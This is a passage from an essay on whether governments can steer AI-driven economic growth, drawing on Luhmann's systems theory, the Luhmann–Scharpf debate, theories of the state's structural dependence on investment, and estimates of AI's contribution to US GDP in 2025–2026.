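Their main precedent is electricity. Productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also required different training and hiring. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a law that takes six years to apply will still take effect in time.

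Narayanan and Kapoor cite figures on AI use from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has since grown a great deal, but the executives' survey and the productivity data discussed earlier show little effect on the wider economy. Their argument has therefore held up reasonably well for jobs and output.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker elsewhere. AI developers have adopted their own tools within months, and slow adoption in hospitals or law firms does not limit how fast investors can pay for chips. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual effects at the start do not show that later effects will resemble those of past technologies. Electric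 motors always needed workers around them, but an AI system that could do a whole job might let new firms grow without old ones having to reorganise.

Adoption is also slow partly because of politics. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators enforce many of the limits on how fast AI is adopted, for instance when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. A government that removed such limits to win a race with another country would have less time to respond to the consequences.

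### Rules that need no new decision

The steam engine's governor responds quickly because the engineer decided beforehand what it should do when the engine speeds up. Laws can work in the same way. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the circuit breakers that followed. Regulators approved them within five weeks. After that, if a share's price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes, trading in it paused almost immediately for five minutes.

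Tax revenue can keep pace with growth too. A 25 per cent tax on AI profits brings in 25 million dollars when profits are 100 million, and 400 million when they are 1.6 billion, without another vote. This works as long as the government can find the profits and the owners cannot move them abroad.

Standing rules go out of date, though, because in Ashby's terms they can counter only the disturbances their drafters provided for. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. As developers buy more chips, more of their models exceed that threshold, and the rule covers them without an amendment. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after four years a developer can match the same model with one eighty-first of the computation and stay below the threshold. The Commission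 can adjust the threshold, but only once someone has noticed the problem and decided to act.

The kind of failure that speed causes therefore depends on what a government is trying to do. If it needs a new law for each new development, it may be unable to act in time, the first of the four failures described at the start. If the law passes but was written for systems that have since changed, the government acts without effect. A panicked response could overshoot and destroy the growth. A tax or limit set beforehand largely avoids these problems. Speed by itself gives no reason to think that governments will lack the will to steer, and a government with the will could prepare such measures now, while the economy is growing at its usual rate.

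### Governments that use AI themselves

A government could also try to shorten T by using AI to monitor firms, draft rules and process applications. In *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) see some promise in this. Large organisations are often unaware of information they already hold. Language models could connect paperwork in a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida, or translate between the jargons of the army and the navy.

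They doubt, however, that AI would remove the main causes of delay. Much of a civil service's work is weighing goals that have no common measure, such as military needs against civilian ones, and a faster computer does not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Statistical models also do worse on rare cases than on common ones, so they may miss the new developments that a government most needs to hear about. Software might have helped to draft the AI Act's technical standards sooner, but it could not have made national governments appoint their regulators.

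Farrell and Shalizi also answer the fear that AI-driven growth will become too complicated for anyone to govern. Markets and bureaucracies have been too complex for any individual to understand since the Industrial Revolution, which Farrell and Shalizi half-seriously call the real Singularity. People cope by simplifying drastically. Buyers learn very little from a price about how a thing was made, and central bankers reduce an entire economy to a few numbers such as inflation. Governments have therefore never needed to understand the economy fully to steer it.

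These simplifications leave things out, and the people who lose from them may struggle to explain how. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. Owners of grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical. Unemployment and output figures might similarly miss much of what AI changes, which would further delay any correction.

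The history that Farrell and Shalizi draw on gives more reason to think that governments can regulate complex industries than that they can do so quickly. British factory inspectors could check how long children worked in a mill without understanding the cotton trade. But Parliament did not create the inspectorate until 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

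## Systems theory on whether politics can steer an economy

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) doubted that politics can steer an economy at all, even a slow-growing one in a country with few foreign rivals. He based this doubt on how modern society divides its work. His theory predates today's AI industry and applies to cotton mills as much as to data centres.

### Payments and power

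In medieval Europe one noble family might own the land, judge the disputes, lead the soldiers and choose the priest. According to Luhmann, modern society has separate systems for these tasks, such as the economy, politics, law and science. He called this functional differentiation. Since no system stands above the others, it has no centre from which anyone could direct all of society.

Each system sorts events by a single distinction, which Luhmann called its code. In law it is legal or illegal, and in science true or false. In politics it is having power or not having it, which in a democracy means being in government or in opposition. Politics provides society with decisions that bind everyone. The code of the economy is paying or not paying.

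Luhmann's systems consist of communications, not people, and the economy consists of payments. Each payment gives somebody the means to make another. An insurer pays an AI firm, the firm pays for chips, and the chip designer pays the factory that makes them. The loop through revenue and compute is such a chain. But Luhmann's description would fit a shrinking economy as well as a growing one.

Operational closure, applied to the economy, is the thesis that only payments connect to payments. The economy still needs courts, roads and trained workers, but an outside event has economic consequences only once it changes who pays for what. Luhmann called such events irritations. In *Irritation Design*, Mölders (2021) quotes Luhmann's account of how each system handles an environmental problem in its own way. Politicians make speeches, prices go up, and scientists start research projects that reveal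 how much more they do not know.

### A levy on data centres

Suppose a government wants to slow AI-driven growth so that workers have longer to adjust. It levies 20 dollars per megawatt-hour on data centres' electricity use. A centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours and owes about 17.5 million dollars.

Parliament considered jobs, fairness and the next election when it debated the levy, but the operator's accounts record only another cost. If the centre costs a billion dollars a year to run, mostly because of its chips, the levy raises that cost by less than 2 per cent. The operator can charge customers more, buy chips that use less electricity, or build its next centre in another country, and will choose whichever is most profitable.

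Of these responses, higher prices slow the use of AI a little, while more efficient chips could speed it up. If the operators replaced all their chips with ones that do twice as much work per unit of electricity, their consumption might fall by 10 per cent while their computing capacity rose by 80 per cent. The ministry could then report that data centres were using less power, as it had hoped, even though AI was growing faster than before.

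The levy can also have effects before it exists. If the government announces that it will apply only to centres built after next year, firms have a reason to start building now. Luhmann stressed this difficulty, and Römhildt (2014), in *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster*, summarises his view that announcing a measure already changes the behaviour the government is trying to steer. Policy then consists of sending signals, watching what happens and adjusting them.

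Politicians judge the levy by its political results. The opposition may promise to abolish it, and the government may keep it because it is popular, whatever it does to data centres. Mayntz and Scharpf recall that Luhmann compared economic policy to a rain dance. He thought that talk of reviving the economy was useful in politics because it shows voters that somebody is doing something.

### What Luhmann meant by steering

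For Luhmann, steering means trying to reduce a difference. A thermostat reduces the difference between a room's temperature and the temperature someone has set. A government might try to reduce the difference between an unemployment rate of 8 per cent and a target of 5 per cent.

Luhmann objected that a difference between the current state of the economy and a target exists only for the system that draws it. A government may want to bring national unemployment down to 5 per cent, but no firm hires people for that purpose. Firms act on differences of their own, such as the one between their costs and a competitor's. Politics can therefore steer only itself, by changing its laws, budgets and agencies. Luhmann granted that these changes have enormous effects on the rest of society, but he did not count the effects as steering and thought nobody could steer them.

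Luhmann gave further reasons why nobody could steer a whole economy. So many things happen in it at once that no government can trace all the causes it would have to control. An economy's reactions also depend on its own past. To explain this, he borrowed the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A vending machine is trivial because the same coin always produces the same drink, whereas an industry is non-trivial because firms that have learned to avoid one levy will respond differently to a second levy of the same size.

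Luhmann accepted that governments can influence firms. By forbidding something or making it expensive, they can change "the relative attraction of the programmes" among which firms choose, as he put it in a passage that Mölders quotes. A company may then build a cleaner factory, and the government may gain votes as the air improves. But the company builds the factory because it is profitable, and another company might go bankrupt under the same rule. Römhildt reports that Luhmann also said in 1988 that governments steer specific differences, not systems, and that only a few differences are suitable. The electricity use of data centres might be one of them. The pace of AI-driven growth is less promising, because it depends on so many things and no single figure measures it.

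### The debate of 1988

At the German Political Science Association's congress in Darmstadt in September 1988, Luhmann and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf discussed whether politics can steer an economy. Luhmann had just written a book on the economy whose chapter on steering flatly denied that politics could direct other systems. According to Römhildt, the chapter outraged political scientists. If Luhmann was right, they could still study who wins office but had little reason to study what governments achieve once in power.

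Scharpf answered with deliberately simple cases. Oil companies protested against unleaded petrol but sold it once environmental law required it. Schools introduced the "new mathematics", a more abstract way of teaching the subject, on political instructions and later dropped it. Even the armed forces were beginning to respond to politicians who wanted disarmament.

A government can steer firms that do not share its reasons. Oil companies probably did sell unleaded petrol only because breaking the law would have cost them more, as Luhmann could reply. His conclusion still does not follow, because the government wanted less lead in the air and got it.

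Scharpf also argued that steering can work because laws apply to people and organisations, most of which have to deal with several systems at once. A company employs lawyers and engineers as well as accountants, and a large research institute often has both a scientific and a commercial director. Scharpf described this ability as multilingual. Officials can acquire it too. He remarked that they do not have to speculate in currencies themselves to work out how speculators will react to a decision.

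Scharpf drew on game theory, which analyses how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. It shows that everyone involved can often anticipate the result. In the example of the levy, an official could foresee that exempting existing data centres would set off a rush to build, and could apply the levy to them from the start. A careful government can therefore plan for some of the side effects that Luhmann regarded as uncontrollable.

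Scharpf thought Luhmann had exaggerated how hard firms are to influence and underestimated how hard it is for politicians to act together. A government needs ministries, parties, regions and often organised interests to agree, or at least not to block one another. Mayntz had reached a similar conclusion from German health policy, where well-organised groups resisted reforms, a more ordinary obstacle than closure. Scharpf conceded that governments fail to steer, or do not try, more often than they succeed. But a few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that steering is impossible, and researchers can try to explain them.

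### Four governments in the 1970s

Scharpf's more substantial evidence was a comparison of Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany, which all had social democratic governments for much of the 1970s. After the oil price rise of 1973, they faced stagflation, high inflation combined with a stagnating economy.

Results differed widely among the four countries. Austria kept unemployment at around 2 per cent with moderate inflation. Sweden also protected jobs but had higher inflation. West Germany kept inflation comparatively low, but unemployment passed a million. In Britain, inflation exceeded 24 per cent in 1975 and unemployment also rose.

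Scharpf attributed the differences to institutions. To keep both unemployment and inflation low, the government had to support demand, the unions had to hold back wage claims, and the central bank had to cooperate. In Austria, all three did so. In West Germany, the central bank was independent and put stable prices first. Britain had many competing unions, and their agreement with the government to restrain wages held for only about two years.

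All four countries had market economies in which firms responded to prices and costs, and the same shock hit all of them. Closure was therefore common to all four and cannot explain the differences between them. Luhmann could still attribute the successes to chance, which is hard to rule out with only four countries. Mayntz and Scharpf admit that the evidence allowed either reading at the level of general theory.

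Mayntz and Scharpf also warn against concluding that any government can steer its economy if it tries. Japan and West Germany did best in the 1980s, and the United States, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands were among the successes of the 1990s. What worked depended on the state of the world economy and on each country's weak points. In the version of their lecture that Scharpf delivered, they compare steering to a sailing regatta and reject the image of a thermostat. The boats have different equipment and unreliable compasses, and the winds change, so nobody can promise when they will arrive, and some may be wrecked. But their crews can still steer, unlike people on a drifting raft.

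### Whether Luhmann was right after all

In a December 2004 lecture, given when they received a prize in memory of Luhmann, Mayntz and Scharpf acknowledged that their findings had by then moved closer to his. But they blamed governments' loss of control on the decision to open markets, not on the closure of social systems.

Their best argument is historical. Foreign trade and investment peaked just before the First World War. After the crash of 1929, governments replaced free trade with tariffs, import licences and controls on foreign currency, and international trade and investment did not return to their earlier peak until the late 1980s. Governments thus reversed economic integration for decades, which should not have happened if the economy had escaped politics through its own closure.

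After 1945, Western governments reopened their economies slowly, under rules that let them take protective measures in a crisis and keep national capital controls. They became better than ever at smoothing out booms and recessions while still benefiting from growing world trade. Mayntz and Scharpf conclude that this arrangement ended more because of politics than because of any inherent resistance of the economy to steering.

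The turn against state intervention from the 1970s also counts against Luhmann's theory. Economists who considered intervention harmful in principle won over finance ministries and central banks. Their ideas spread through the business press and through people who moved between universities and government. Oxford economists even held a seminar for the cabinet of the British Labour prime minister James Callaghan. Many politicians understood the economists' argument and acted on it, whereas on Luhmann's account they should have registered it only as a disturbance and judged it by its use against the opposition.

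The lecture is more convincing about closure than about how freely governments chose to open their economies. It lists shocks from abroad that national policy could not keep out, including inflation from the United States during the Vietnam War and violent swings in exchange rates. Many governments turned to open markets when their old methods had stopped working. Closing an economy again would be expensive, as the 1930s showed. International bodies have not replaced the control that governments gave up. European Union member states, for instance, often want different things.

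For AI, whether an international agreement could restore political control depends on why control was lost. If operators escape a levy by building abroad, several countries could address this by agreeing to charge the same levy, though such an agreement is hard to reach. If closure were the cause, no agreement would help, because a worldwide levy would reach firms as a cost, just as a national one does.

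### Steering through context and procedure

The sociologist Helmut Willke and the legal scholar Gunther Teubner accept much of Luhmann's theory but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. Even if a government cannot determine how a system works, it may be able to get the system to take account of the harm it does to others. Mölders traces how they developed this idea from the 1980s onwards.

Willke's version is steering through context, in which the government sets conditions and lets firms and other organisations decide how to meet them. It could, for example, leave the number of data centres open but connect each new one only after its operator had agreed with the grid company and the local council on how to supply it. Willke hopes that the people who run a system will recognise how it affects other systems and limit themselves to options that the others can survive. More recently he has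 proposed that parliaments hand special problems to expert bodies modelled on central banks and regulatory agencies.

Teubner is known for the idea of reflexive law, which regulates how others regulate themselves. In collective bargaining, for example, the law can determine who may negotiate, when a strike is legal and whom an agreement binds, and leave wages to unions and employers. A reflexive law for AI might require each developer to have an independent safety board with the right to publish its objections, without parliament deciding which models are safe. In his later work Teubner relies less on the state. He expects the media, protest movements, unions and professions to put pressure on companies, and does not consider such pressure inferior to legal sanctions.

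These methods require less knowledge than detailed commands, which suits a technology that officials struggle to follow. But they depend on someone in or near the firm being able and willing to resist it. Collective bargaining raised wages because workers could strike, and a right to be heard would have achieved much less. A developer afraid of losing to competitors may also treat its safety board as a formality. Mölders himself considers success unlikely at each step, since few outside messages disturb a system, fewer still lead anyone in it to reconsider, and some people are better able than others to make a message hard to ignore.

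*Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* (Scharpf, 1991) describes how negotiation, a more familiar process, achieves much the same thing. Scharpf notes that Luhmann had by then accepted that successful interventions "are possible and occur on a massive scale". In German social policy, unions, employers, churches and local authorities work out most of a measure with the parties' specialists before parliament votes on it. Each participant knows one field well and can vouch that the solution will work there. When they agree, it no longer matters much that the systems are opaque to one another.

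Governments that steer by negotiating with industries give up the power to command them. Scharpf observes that one could just as well describe such arrangements as industries using the powers of the state to solve their own problems. That is a serious risk for AI policy, since a regulator who negotiates with developers depends on them for much of the information. Negotiation is also slow. The parties have to share information to find the best solution, but each can gain a larger share of the benefits by bluffing.

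Scharpf thought the alternatives were often worse. Socialist governments that tried to subject the economy directly to political aims blocked what it was good at. Interventions that left the economy's logic alone often had no effect, or effects that nobody could calculate. Of the four ways to fail, the first approach leads to destroying the growth, and the second tends to lead to government action that has no effect. Luhmann's theory is useful as a warning about both.

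### If AI agents made most of the payments

Neither Kulveit and colleagues, who fear gradual disempowerment, nor Farrell and Shalizi, who are less alarmed, base their arguments on operational closure, and Luhmann died long before AI agents could make purchases. Any claim about what his theory and Scharpf's reply imply about such agents is therefore an inference.

In Luhmann's theory, the economy consists of payments rather than people, so a payment by an AI agent has the same place in it as one by a purchasing manager. AI agents would therefore not make the economy any more closed than it already is.

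Scharpf's reply would be weakened more, because it relies on people who belong to several systems at once. The purchasing manager also votes, reads the news and may live near a data centre. Mayntz and Scharpf cite research finding that financial incentives influenced firms considerably more when the government also tried to persuade them. They also mention Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic in 1995. Shell gave up the plan after drivers boycotted its petrol stations and environmental campaigners made clear what the boycott was for. An AI agent instructed only to buy fuel at the lowest price would not have joined the boycott.

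A government could thus lose persuasion as a tool, while prices became a more effective one. Agents might respond to a levy within minutes, and officials could test a draft law on similar agents before parliament passed it. But agents could also search for loopholes far more thoroughly than any tax department. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The firm that uses an agent decides how narrow it is, and a government can regulate that decision. It could require purchasing agents to follow environmental rules even where breaking them would be cheaper, and make owners liable if their agents did not comply. This would work as long as a court could find an owner and enforce a judgment. If AI systems came to own assets with no person or company behind them, the government would no longer have Scharpf's organisations with legal departments to address.

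### What closure implies

Closure makes steering impossible only if steering means bringing the whole economy into a state the government has chosen. Berghofer (2012), in *Zur Steuerungs(un)fähigkeit von Politik*, criticises Luhmann for judging governments by this standard when Luhmann himself considers it obsolete. Mayntz had objected earlier that not even power-hungry politicians in the post-war democracies thought they had that much power. Römhildt concludes that the two sides partly talked past each other, since Luhmann was asking about whole systems and Scharpf about particular policies. Scharpf's question is more relevant to the four goals of steering AI-driven growth. For example, a government can tax and redistribute income from AI without controlling everything firms do with their money.

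Closure implies that steering is indirect. Firms usually obey rules for their own reasons, so a government has to choose measures that make the result it wants the best option for the firm. Factory Acts and taxes on cotton mills had to work this way too. Luhmann's theory therefore gives no reason to think that AI-driven growth is harder to steer than industrial growth was.

How predictable the result will be depends on the measure and on how much experience governments have with it. Finance ministries have taxed petrol for decades and can estimate fairly well how much less people will buy if the tax goes up. They have no such record for AI, and if the industry changes completely every few years, what they learn from one levy may not apply to the next. Some measures leave firms less room to respond than a levy does. Mölders discusses work by Joren Jacobs and Kristof Van Assche on physical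 obstacles that affect a system whether or not anyone in it has a concept for them. A data centre cannot run without a grid connection or a generator, however much its owner is willing to pay for electricity.

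## Why governments depend on the growth they would steer

A government that can refuse data centres a grid connection can slow AI effectively, but it loses investment each time it refuses. Governments in market economies rely on private investment for jobs, tax revenue and votes. This reliance, known as structural dependence, limits what they are willing to do even if no company lobbies them. A government could therefore have the means to steer AI-driven growth but be unwilling to use them.

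### Punishment that nobody plans

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described the mechanism in *The Market as Prison* (1982). A government can forbid companies from doing things, but in a market economy it cannot order them to invest or hire. Companies invest and hire when they expect a profit. If a policy lowers the profit they expect, they invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame whoever is in office. Lindblom called this a punishment, although nobody has to intend it, because it happens even if each company is only looking after its own business.

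Suppose a company wants to build a data centre for 1 billion dollars, expects it to earn 120 million a year and can borrow at 8 per cent. The state government then requires the company to pay 50 million a year towards the electricity grid. The expected return falls from 12 per cent to 7, below the interest rate, and the company drops the project. Its managers have made no threats and may even consider the rule fair. But the builders who were counting on the work have to look elsewhere, and the governor has to explain why the data centre was not built.

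Lindblom compared the market to a prison because politicians avoid policies they expect it to punish. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same relationship between Tesla and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where the company opened a large factory.

In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, reprinted in Jacobin in 2020), the sociologist Fred Block argues that even officials who dislike business protect it, because they need a reasonable level of economic activity. In a slump, tax revenue falls, borrowing gets harder, and the public turns against the government. Officials therefore pay attention to business confidence, the sum of companies' judgements about whether a country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether the economy will grow.

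Block argues that business confidence is short-sighted. Investors consider politics only as it affects their profits, so they may react badly to a reform that would help business in the long run. A safety rule could lower AI companies' share prices on the day parliament passed it, even if it later prevented an AI disaster and the public revolt against the industry that would have followed.

Block traces what can happen to a reforming government, drawing partly on Chile under Salvador Allende. After the election, speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. If the government continues its reforms, prices rise and money leaves the country, so it imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls frighten companies into investing even less. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses its majority or the army overthrows it. Block thinks all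 this can happen without a conspiracy. Chile is an awkward example, though, because the US government was working against Allende, so nobody can tell whether investors alone would have brought him down.

Governments nevertheless took on far more tasks during the twentieth century. Block attributes this to pressure from workers and to officials' interest in gaining more power. Officials weigh both against business confidence and tend to choose the version of a reform that offends investors least.

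### How much redistribution investment can survive

*Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025), an essay in the journal Catalyst, separates a weak version of structural dependence from a strong one. In the weak version, companies under capitalism will not invest for long without profit and workers cannot live on less than subsistence, but many divisions of income are possible between those limits. In the strong version, only one division is possible, because any attempt to raise workers' share makes owners stop investing, and the resulting slump soon forces the government to give up. The essay accepts the weak version and blames the strong one for decades of pessimism on the left.

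Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) examined the theory with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. Workers want higher wages, and owners decide how to divide their profits between investment and consumption. Higher wages leave owners with less profit to invest and less incentive to invest it, so workers who care about their future income have a reason to hold back. But a government can also raise workers' consumption by taxing owners and paying the money to workers. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that, with the right taxes, virtually any division of consumption between the two groups is compatible with continued investment.

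A suitable tax falls on the profits that owners take out for themselves and spares the profits they invest. A simple calculation shows why it does no harm. Let t be this year's tax rate, t′ next year's rate, and r the return on investment. An owner can take out a dollar of profit now and keep 1 − t, or invest it and keep (1 + r)(1 − t′) next year. Each dollar of consumption given up today therefore buys

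(1 + r)(1 − t′) / (1 − t)

dollars of consumption next year. If the rate stays the same, the tax terms cancel and leave 1 + r. With a return of 10 per cent and no tax, the owner chooses between 1 dollar now and 1.10 next year. With a tax of 50 per cent, the choice is between 50 cents and 55. The owner is much poorer, but waiting still pays 10 per cent.

An ordinary profits tax also falls on the profits that owners reinvest. At a rate of 50 per cent, an owner keeps 50 cents of each dollar of profit. If the owner invests that at 10 per cent, it earns 5 cents, and half of that goes in tax, so the return falls from 10 per cent to 5.

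Governments become dependent on investors again when owners expect a tax increase. Suppose the tax on uninvested profits is 20 per cent today and an owner expects 30 per cent next year. The owner can take a dollar of profit now and keep 80 cents, or invest it at a 10 per cent return and keep 77 cents later, so investing loses money. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that a policy that does not affect investment once it is in force can still reduce investment while owners wait for the policy to start. In a democracy they usually do have to wait, because parties campaign on their tax plans and parliaments debate them, and slower lawmaking prolongs the drop in investment.

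Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that investors' ability to move capital abroad adds to the constraints on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. As long as taxes are stable, a government can collect substantial sums from uninvested profits without driving investment away.

The model is encouraging for a government that wants to share the gains from AI, provided it can convince investors that the tax rate will not change. It does not help a government that wants to slow AI-driven growth, because that government wants investment to fall and has to accept the consequences. In practice, a tax on uninvested profits would raise almost nothing from AI developers while the boom lasts, because they currently invest far more than they earn. It would raise a good deal from a profitable supplier such as Nvidia.

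### How much US growth comes from AI

How severely investors could punish the US government for restraining AI depends on how much the economy relies on AI investment. Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1%* summarises the most quoted estimate of this reliance, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports a far lower estimate from the consultancy Capital Economics. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets out data for tracking the boom, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimates for two quarters.

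| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | All investment in information-processing equipment and software | 92% of growth |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | AI investment | 0.3 percentage points |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | AI investment before subtracting imports | 0.75 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | AI investment after subtracting imports | 0.14 points |
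| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | AI investment after subtracting imports | 0.73 points, out of 2.1 |

Imports explain much of the disagreement. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from what it spends. According to ColoradoBiz, computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and American chip companies make many of their products in Asia. If a company spends $1 billion on a US data centre and $700 million of that goes to imported equipment, US GDP rises by only $300 million.

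Furman's percentage is calculated without this subtraction, and it includes ordinary office laptops and payroll software. Without the categories it covers, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent, which puts total growth at a little over 1 per cent. Almost any expanding industry accounts for a large share of such a small total.

The effect of imports also varies by quarter. Imports cancelled about four fifths of the contribution from AI spending at the end of 2025, and well under half in the following quarter.

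CBS News also reports an estimate by Federal Reserve researchers that AI-related spending made up roughly 20 per cent of US GDP over the preceding year, but the researchers almost certainly meant 20 per cent of GDP growth. A fifth of US GDP is more than 6 trillion dollars, while the same article puts this year's spending by the largest data centre builders at around 800 billion. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes a study by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that puts total spending on AI computing power at only about 250 billion a year. With the economy growing at about 2 per cent, a fifth of growth would be 0.4 percentage points, which lies between the Federal Reserve economists' net figures for the two quarters.

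Official statistics may also subtract too much for imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical chip. Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make one and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 in value, which ought to count as an American export. But the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, and nobody paid separately for the design, so statisticians record no export. They add $50,000 of spending, subtract $50,000 of imports, and conclude that the chip contributed nothing to US output.

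Epoch AI estimates that measured growth over the past year was about 0.3 points too low as a result. Adding those 0.3 points would double Capital Economics' figure, to around a quarter of US growth. The true loss from a slowdown might be smaller, because investors would have put their money into something else without AI, as critics cited in Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers* point out. But there is little sign that investors had other projects ready. An analyst at the consultancy Pantheon calculated that American companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk without AI, according to Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

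### Share prices and the fall of November 2026

A fall in share prices could harm US growth more than a fall in AI spending. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has almost doubled in three years, and richer households have spent part of the gain. Capital Economics estimates that this spending adds about 0.5 points to US growth in 2026. If the index fell 20 per cent, the effect would be to subtract about 0.5 points instead, a swing of one point. A 10 per cent fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1 points off growth. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* also cites research in which rising wealth accounts for about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025.

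Investors can hurt a government before any company cancels a data centre. On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, shares in Nvidia fell 9 per cent and shares in its competitor AMD fell 15 per cent, as investors feared that a Democratic Congress would slow data-centre construction. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was heading for a loss of more than 2 trillion dollars, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30 per cent of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

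This looks like the anticipation effect that Przeworski and Wallerstein described, since the new Congress had not yet met. But politics was only one cause. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, and investors were already nervous about neoclouds, the smaller companies such as CoreWeave that supply AI computing capacity. These companies were finding it harder to raise money, and the cost of insuring against a CoreWeave default rose to a record. Many investors also doubted that AI would ever earn enough to justify the spending. Nobody can say how far shares would have fallen after a different election.

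Not all owners of capital expected to lose from slower construction. The day before, shares in the largest cloud companies had held up while other technology shares fell. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* attributes this to bets that slower construction would limit these companies' spending, though their shares also fell on the 5th. A company that builds mainly because its rivals do may gain from a rule that restrains them all.

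State politicians have less to fear from blocking data centres than national ones do. Salon reports that Meta expects about 5,000 people to build its Louisiana data centre but only 500 to work there afterwards. A Texas site with some 1,500 builders will have around 100 permanent staff. A state that turns such a project away gives up a few years of construction work but not many permanent jobs, while a fall in AI shares affects savers all over the country. This may help explain why New York and Texas have paused construction and Congress has not.

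### Wanting limits and fearing them

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (Noahpinion, August 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith supports eventually restricting the physical resources that go to AI, because people and data centres compete for energy. AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price beyond what ordinary households can pay. In the short run, however, he expects a widespread ban on data centres to cut off the main source of US growth, put many people out of work and shrink their retirement savings. Bans in a few states would do little harm because companies could build in others, so the danger is a ban by nearly every state or by the federal government.

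"Blow up" is probably too strong. If Capital Economics' estimate for a 10 per cent fall in AI spending scales proportionally, a complete halt would reduce growth by about one percentage point. A 20 per cent fall in share prices would take off another. Together they would wipe out roughly a year's growth, which is serious but well short of a collapse. Projects that already have permits would probably continue, which would spread out the loss. But shares could fall much further, and the calculation leaves out the effects on AI companies' lenders.

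Debt makes a slowdown more dangerous. A company that buys chips out of its own profits can stop buying and grow more slowly, but one that borrowed to buy them still has to repay the loan, and if it fails, its lenders lose money too. In December 2025, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, drew comfort from AI companies' positive cash flows, which many companies in the dotcom boom had lacked (BBC, *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*). By July 2026 the Bank was more worried. Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says* reports that it listed AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the threats to the British financial system, and questioned how soon AI would raise productivity. The Bank repeated its warning about debt in November, when Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over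 $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Borrowing on this scale exposes more people to losses. It also makes governments depend on projects they don't control. British lenders, for example, could lose money on a failed American data centre over which the British government has no say.

### Whether dependence grows with AI

A slowdown in AI investment does more damage as AI's share of the economy grows. If AI investment is 2 per cent of output and half of it disappears, output falls by 1 per cent, before allowing for imports; if it is 10 per cent, output falls by 5 per cent. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's profits kept growing at their current pace, the growth missing from US statistics would reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. A government whose economy relied that much on one company would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting it.

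Chips age quickly, which adds to the pressure. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, note that companies benefit from each cheaper and more powerful generation of chips only if they keep investing. A two-year pause in buying chips would therefore set a country back more than a similar pause in building roads.

The effect of AI on jobs could make governments less dependent on this growth. In Lindblom's account, voters punish the government when investment falls because they rely on investment for jobs. If most new investment went into machines that replaced workers, many voters would not mind if owners refused to invest. The polls that Smith quotes fit this. In one by Gallup, 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, a higher share than ever opposed nuclear plants.

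Governments could become dependent on AI growth again if they paid pensions and benefits out of taxes on AI profits. Voters who lived on those benefits might then defend AI growth more firmly than they do today. Dependence is therefore likely to grow overall, but it could dip while AI is already taking jobs and the government has not yet begun to share out the income. During that time a politician could win votes by restraining AI, although falling share prices would still hurt.

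### What a crash would change

Block thinks a crash can free governments, within limits, from the fear that their policies will reduce investment. In a depression, companies are hardly investing, so they have little left to withhold, while voters demand action. When Franklin Roosevelt became US president in 1933, he could appoint a Treasury secretary from outside the financial industry and take the country off the gold standard. Investors did not flee, because other countries looked even less safe. His government later created public pensions and unemployment insurance and strengthened trade unions.

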